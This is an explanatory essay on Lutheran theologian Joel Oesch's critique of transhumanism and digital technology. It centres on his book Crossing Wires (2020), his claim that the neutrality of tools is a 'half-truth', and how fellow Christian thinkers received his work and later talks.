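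Other parts of his case do not depend on religious belief. In 2015 he warned that life extension could leave poor countries behind and create permanent castes. A secular reader can share that worry, but it is a reason to distribute the treatment fairly, and it would disappear if everyone could have it. Oesch could also have drawn on philosophers and cognitive scientists who argue that human thinking depends on having a body. If they are right, uploading might fail for reasons unrelated to God.

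For those who do share the creed, the framework offers a clear answer on uploading but much less help with the robotic eye. Oesch wants Christians to work in technology and compares them to soldiers, who train to handle dangerous things for the sake of their neighbors. A Lutheran engineer could accept all three supports and build the eye for blind patients, but she would still have to decide whether to add night vision.

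## Crossing Wires (2020), its reception and later statements

Oesch's 2018 article was for readers who already knew about transhumanism and were comfortable with scholarly writing. In *Crossing Wires*, he made much the same case for people who might never have heard of it. Wipf and Stock, whose academic imprint Pickwick had published his dissertation, released the book in December 2020. It has nine chapters and about 170 pages. The publisher advertises its "refreshing approachability", and the opening chapter fits that description. Oesch addresses the reader directly, jokes about his power drill and mostly leaves philosophers out.

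Oesch's previous book ended with the Singularity, and *Crossing Wires* begins with transhumanism before turning to social networks. Judging by their titles, the middle chapters cover the appeal of new gadgets, freedom and the body, "Digital Sex", politics, and "Work, Play, and Rest", and the last two cover the resurrection and the Christian person. According to the publisher, Oesch recommends "embodied, empathetic communities of grace" as an antidote to a society that loves and trusts its devices too much.

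The new order has a drawback. Readers reach Facebook only after meeting people who want to live for centuries, and they may conclude that using a phone is a milder form of the same thing. But plenty of people who can't put their phones down don't want to change human nature. Oesch therefore has to connect the two subjects, which he does in the first chapter with a claim about tools.

### The half-truth about tools

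Oesch asks the reader to imagine waking up on a three-hundredth birthday, content, clear-headed and in perfect health. The reader made the art that fills the house and composed the music. The plan for the day is meditation, poetry and a hike. Strangers sometimes stare at the reader's custom violet eyes. Oesch thinks the next twenty years of digital and robotic technology may bring about such a future. He must mean that the decisive inventions could arrive by 2040, since nobody will be three hundred years old by then.

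The scene covers the three transhumanist aims of long life, a better mind and lasting happiness. The morning it describes is still physical, with breakfast and muscles ready for the trail, and nobody in it has given up their body. Oesch doesn't point out that the scene has no company in it, but the solitude may be deliberate, because he goes on to describe a darker possible future, full of connectivity and "emptied of empathy and genuine community".

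He then takes up the common saying that technology is neutral and only its use is good or bad. He calls the neutrality of tools "more of a half-truth". He agrees that people rightly judge acts and not objects, and that his drill could do evil only if he used it for an evil purpose. But he thinks that some tools, "even when operated as intended, change the user in some fundamental ways." His example is a married couple on vacation: the husband has brought his smartphone, and the wife has purposely left hers at home. Oesch expects the husband to be more on edge, more of a slave to the itinerary and much more likely to drive his wife crazy.

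Most readers will recognize the couple, but they are poor evidence about the effect of phones, because a woman who decides to leave her phone at home is probably already better at relaxing. A fairer test would compare the husband on two vacations, one with his phone and one without.

Someone who believes in neutrality could also reply that the husband is free to switch the device off. Oesch's answer would have to rest on the words "as intended". A phone that interrupts dinner with a message is working as its makers intended, and its owner has to resist the design to avoid the interruption, whereas leaving a drill in the garage takes no willpower. This is the sound part of the argument. It doesn't make phones wicked, but it gives buyers a reason to consider how a device will affect them on an ordinary day, as well as what they plan to do with it.

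Oesch also predicts that digital tools will change their users more as the tools become more powerful and complex, but that doesn't follow. An MRI scanner is far more complex than a phone, yet it doesn't change patients' habits. Phones affect people so much because people carry them all day and because many companies make money from their users' attention.

Oesch writes that he "no longer" agrees that tools are neutral, so he evidently once did. His 2013 advice fits that older view better. Under that view, a congregation could safely treat Facebook as a marketplace as long as its members remembered what a marketplace was for. If a network changes even the people who use it properly, remembering its purpose won't be enough, and a pastor might have to talk about how many hours members spend on it. His view changed in degree, though, since he already worried in 2013 about what networks did to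 people's habits of mind.

Other Christian critics of transhumanism had made the point before him. According to a review in Reading Religion, Jacob Shatzer opens *Transhumanism and the Image of God* (2019) by arguing that technology is never value-neutral, because devices steadily shape their users' moral views and everyday choices. Oesch's "half-truth" is a weaker claim than "never" and easier to defend, because it allows for cases like the drill. It also allows for benefits. In 2018 Oesch had quoted Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to computers, on life with a smartphone: "newly free in some ways, newly yoked in others". The vacation story shows only the loss of freedom, though the same phone would let the husband find a doctor or say good night to his children.

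The whole purpose of transhumanist tools is to change their users. Oesch concludes that people must examine these tools thoroughly, and he could have added another reason for doing so. A man who buys a drill can judge a month later whether it was worth the money by the same standards he had when he bought it. If he takes a treatment that makes him permanently content, he will probably approve of it afterward whatever he has lost, so his approval is weak evidence that he chose well. But a good education or a religious conversion can also change the standards by which people later judge it. The argument therefore supports caution about irreversible changes, but not a general refusal to change.

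Oesch wants readers to see all this as a present concern. He mentions enthusiasts who have magnets implanted in their fingertips to gain a sort of sixth sense, driverless cars in American cities, and robots that care for old people in Japan or greet visitors in Singapore. Only the magnets have much to do with transhumanism, since the cars and robots don't change human nature. He argues more broadly that transhumanists take an ordinary enthusiasm for progress to its logical conclusion. He says readers who can't think of an objection may already be thinking like transhumanists.

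### Max More and the choice of a body

Oesch defines transhumanism twice and treats the definitions as equivalent. In the milder one, human nature isn't fixed, and people can use technology and reason to live longer, better lives. In the stronger one, they "can and should" change their nature as they please, by every means available. The only limit Oesch mentions is that nobody may interfere with another person's freedom to do the same. A researcher working on a cure for aging could accept the milder definition and still be appalled by "every means".

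Oesch explains the prefix by comparing transhumanism with transgender and "trans-racial" identity, and says that "trans-" means fluid or moving. This is doubtful as an account of the word's origin, because the biologist Julian Huxley was already using "transhumanism" in the 1950s for the idea of humanity going beyond itself. But Martine Rothblatt, a transgender entrepreneur and transhumanist, made the same connection between transgender identity and transhumanism approvingly in *From Transgender to Transhuman*. Oesch also gives a simpler explanation, closer to Huxley's, that transhumanism is supposed to take people from one place to another, like a transcontinental flight.

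Oesch's main criticism is that transhumanists locate the person entirely in the mind. He writes that they see the body as contributing nothing to a person's essential identity and as a set of arbitrary limits left over from evolution, such as the size of the skull or the range of the eyes. On this view, a person might as well add an eye at the back of the head or skin that can photosynthesize.

He then quotes a reply from Max More, who founded the Extropy Institute, an early transhumanist organization. More denies that transhumanists find the body disgusting or frightening. He calls it a "marvelous yet flawed piece of engineering", as he would expect from a "blind watchmaker", Richard Dawkins's phrase for natural selection, a process without foresight. According to More, transhumanists typically want to choose the body's form and to "inhabit different bodies, including virtual ones". He calls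 this morphological freedom. It is a right and not a duty, so Oesch's "should" goes too far on this point.

Oesch deserves credit for printing More's reply at some length. More answers the accusation of contempt well, since people who want to improve something don't usually hate it. But the charge was about identity, and More's own wording supports Oesch. A person who can inhabit one body after another must be distinct from all of them, even if the person values them. In 2018, Oesch had counted More among the tamer transhumanists, but this passage puts More closer to Kurzweil.

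More could still argue that a person always needs some body but not any particular one, which is different from thinking that a mind could do without a body. This view faintly resembles what Paul tells the Corinthians about the resurrection, where the body that dies is like a seed and the body that rises is like the plant. Christians who follow Paul would add that the plant grows from that very seed and that God decides what it will look like. Their disagreement with More is therefore about whether the new body must be continuous with the old one and who chooses its form.

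In his comments on the quotation, Oesch thinks transhumanism has to come out of an evolutionary view of the world, in which enhanced people are the next stage. Many transhumanists do talk this way, but the step isn't automatic, just as it wasn't from La Mettrie's machine. Oesch also observes that More treats the freedom to choose one's own form as a supreme value, and says this kind of freedom will need careful thought.

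Two of the later chapters are titled "Freedom and the Body" and "Civics, Politics, and the Free Person". A Lutheran theologian who writes about the free person very likely has Martin Luther's *The Freedom of a Christian* (1520) in mind. Luther argued that Christians don't have to earn God's favor and are therefore free to serve their neighbors. On that understanding, the question to ask about a pair of robotic arms is who else would benefit from them. A firefighter could give a good answer more easily than the owner of the violet eyes could.

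### Christians who support transhumanism

Oesch says that most transhumanists are atheists. He expects readers to assume that the movement is the opposite of Christianity, but warns that this isn't entirely accurate. Some Christian thinkers have cautiously supported it because they believe their faith already contains most of it. Christians speak of passing from an old world to a new creation, from life to eternal life and from sinner to saint. They also teach that the present body isn't the final one and that disease and death will end at the resurrection. These thinkers see no reason to be shocked by gene therapy if God's plan is to transform people.

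The verse Oesch cites for the new creation, 2 Corinthians 5:17, is weak support here. Paul says that anyone in Christ *is* a new creation, and he was writing to people who still had their old bodies and would die in them, so the change he describes wasn't biological. The argument from the resurrection is better, because the resurrection is a hope for a different kind of body.

Oesch saves his full answer for later in the book. Until then he asks readers to keep an open mind and says they may agree with many of transhumanism's core principles. But he gives some of his reasons right away. Treating the body as "a big pile of play-doh to be molded" seems to him at odds with the biblical understanding of man and woman. Ordinary transhumanism also relies on human effort alone, with no God who wills people into a glorious future.

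A Christian transhumanist could accept that last point and say that God works through human effort. Lutherans would find it hard to object, because they commonly teach that God feeds people through farmers and bakers and heals them through doctors. Oesch himself makes vocation one of the three supports of human identity. If God can cure an infection through a pharmacist, it isn't obvious why aging should be different.

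A stronger reply is that Christians hope God will raise people who died long ago, and no therapy can help them. Even a perfect treatment for aging would only postpone death for those alive when it arrived. It might be a very good thing to have, but it wouldn't be a version of the resurrection. Christians can accept this reply and still support medical research, as long as they don't confuse the two hopes.

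Christians were debating transhumanism when the book appeared. In June 2020, Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith, the journal of an association of Christians in the sciences, published a theme issue on the subject. One article was called "A Theological Embrace of Transhuman and Posthuman Beings", and another discussed whether transhumanism was "Christian Destiny or Distraction?"

The movement has since become more visible. Peters (2024) writes that a "magniloquent" Christian transhumanism has arrived and has "rightfully drawn disciples". He quotes the Christian Transhumanist Association, which wants people of faith to take part in conversations about artificial intelligence, space exploration and genetic engineering. Oesch's book is consistent with that aim.

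Chris Benek, a Presbyterian minister and a founding co-chair of the association, is a less obvious target for Oesch than More is. In a keynote address, Benek urged Christian transhumanists to put the formation of virtue first, to prepare for a crisis of automation and to be humble about their theological differences. These priorities have little to do with escaping the body, so the charge of treating the mind as everything fits More's virtual bodies much better than it fits Benek's concerns.

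### Readers and fellow Lutherans

Scholars seem to have given the book only modest attention. The Journal of Moral Theology published Simeiqi He's two-page review, *Joel Oesch, Crossing Wires* (2022), in July, filed under technology, transhumanism and Christian anthropology (the study of human nature in the light of Christian belief). The journal belongs to a different church tradition from Oesch's. *Vocation, Friendship, and the Catholic Moral Tradition* (2022), one of its special issues, describes its field as "Catholic moral theology". Catholics are a natural audience for Oesch, since they share his emphasis on the sacraments. Calvin University, a Reformed school in Michigan, includes *Crossing Wires* in its online hub of resources on faith and technology.

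Within the LCMS, Oesch is one of a growing number of people who write and speak about these subjects. Joshua Pauling co-wrote *Are We All Cyborgs Now?*, whose title sounds like a reply to another line of Turkle's that Oesch quoted in 2018, "We are all cyborgs now." Scott Stiegemeyer, who teaches theology and bioethics at Irvine, answered questions about artificial intelligence for KFUO, a Lutheran radio station, including whether AI is evil and whether it has good, bad and neutral uses. The second question is about uses, so it does not cover the issue Oesch raises in his first chapter, whether a tool can change someone who uses it well.

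Concordia Seminary's *34th Annual Theological Symposium* (2024) gives the best view of the whole group. The two-day conference, held in St. Louis that September, addressed the "promise and peril" of technology for the church. Several speakers shared Oesch's concern that people are forgetting they are creatures. David Edwards, a chaplain with the LCMS mission office, proposed to show how technology could support "creatureliness" as well as diminish it. William Fredstrom, a pastor and doctoral student, drew on Luther and the farmer and essayist Wendell Berry to recommend learning to pray and caring for a particular place. Caring for a place is close to the local bondedness that Oesch found in Bonhoeffer.

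Jeffrey Bishop, a philosopher at Saint Louis University and not from the LCMS, was the speaker who came nearest to Oesch's view of tools. He described humans as creatures who "produce tools and are produced by tools". This view goes further than Oesch's and also includes the drill, because people who have always had tools never had an untouched nature for the tools to spoil.

Others at the conference were more hopeful. Mark Wolf, who teaches communication at Concordia University Wisconsin, spoke about making video games as a religious activity, in which designers build small worlds in imitation of God's creation. It is hard to say how much any of these people owe to Oesch, since they were reading many of the same authors, shared his concerns about phones, and could easily have reached similar conclusions without his book.

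### Podcasts and talks since 2020

Two months before *Crossing Wires* came out, Oesch and his podcast partner Daniel Deen discussed death in front of their combined classes, and the students asked questions. Concordia University Irvine posted the conversation in October 2020 as "Virtually Dead" and described its subject as transhumanism and technology that people use "to try and outwit the Grim Reaper".

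Many of his later podcasts have little or nothing to do with technology. In February 2021 he discussed the riot at the US Capitol with the historian Caleb Karges. That November, the university's podcast, Cui Bono Cast, released a conversation with Deen on whether curiosity is good for people. KFUO introduces Oesch in its *Crosswise* interviews as director of the summer program for high school students.

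When he does return to technology, the subject is usually sex and love, as it was on the podcast in 2016. In Concordia University Irvine's *Artificial Romance*, he spoke at a student residence about "AI love, robot sex, and other disembodied forms of relationships". The university gives no date for the episode, but its number places it just after *International Love* (2021), from March, and before *Opening Convocation 2021* (2021), which opened the next season in August. The talk therefore came out more than a year before ChatGPT made conversation with a machine common.

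"Disembodied" covers very different cases here. Two people who fall in love by video call are both real but are not in the same room. A sex robot is physically present, but there is probably nobody there to love. An AI companion on a phone has no body and, as far as anyone knows, no point of view. Oesch's older arguments apply best to the couple, who could solve the problem by meeting in person. For the machines, his account of Bonhoeffer is more useful than his worries about distance, because reciprocal trust requires someone on the other side who can also be let down, and physical closeness can't provide that.

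Oesch does not appear to have taken a public position on the risks of advanced AI. Other speakers addressed that subject at the 2024 symposium. David Maxwell of Concordia Seminary and Joshua Hollmann of Concordia University, St. Paul, gave the main lecture on artificial intelligence and the soul. Hollmann later discussed trust and technology in the Tim Ahlman Podcast episode *Is AI Making Us Less Human?*. Miguel Gonzalez Feliciano, a pastor in Iowa, warned that AI art copies the styles of human artists.

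Oesch's session was *Look But Don't Touch* (2024), a 45-minute talk on excarnation and sexuality. The seminary lists loneliness, pornography and the resurrection among its topics. The names attached to the talk include Bonhoeffer, Taylor, Kurzweil and Turkle, who all appear in his earlier work, and Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist. McLuhan argued that a medium changes people whatever its content, an older and bolder form of the claim about tools. According to Concordia Theology's *Technology and the Church*, the seminary has put recordings of the sessions online. It offers Oesch's for free and suggests it for Bible studies and sermon preparation.

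In the summary, Oesch says that communities are moving from face-to-face meetings to "digital gathering spaces" and that many people are left wondering where everybody went. He adds that this forces Christians to defend the value of the human body, which they formerly assumed. His own 2013 article suggests that Christians could not always assume it, since it describes Irenaeus defending the body's value against the Gnostics.
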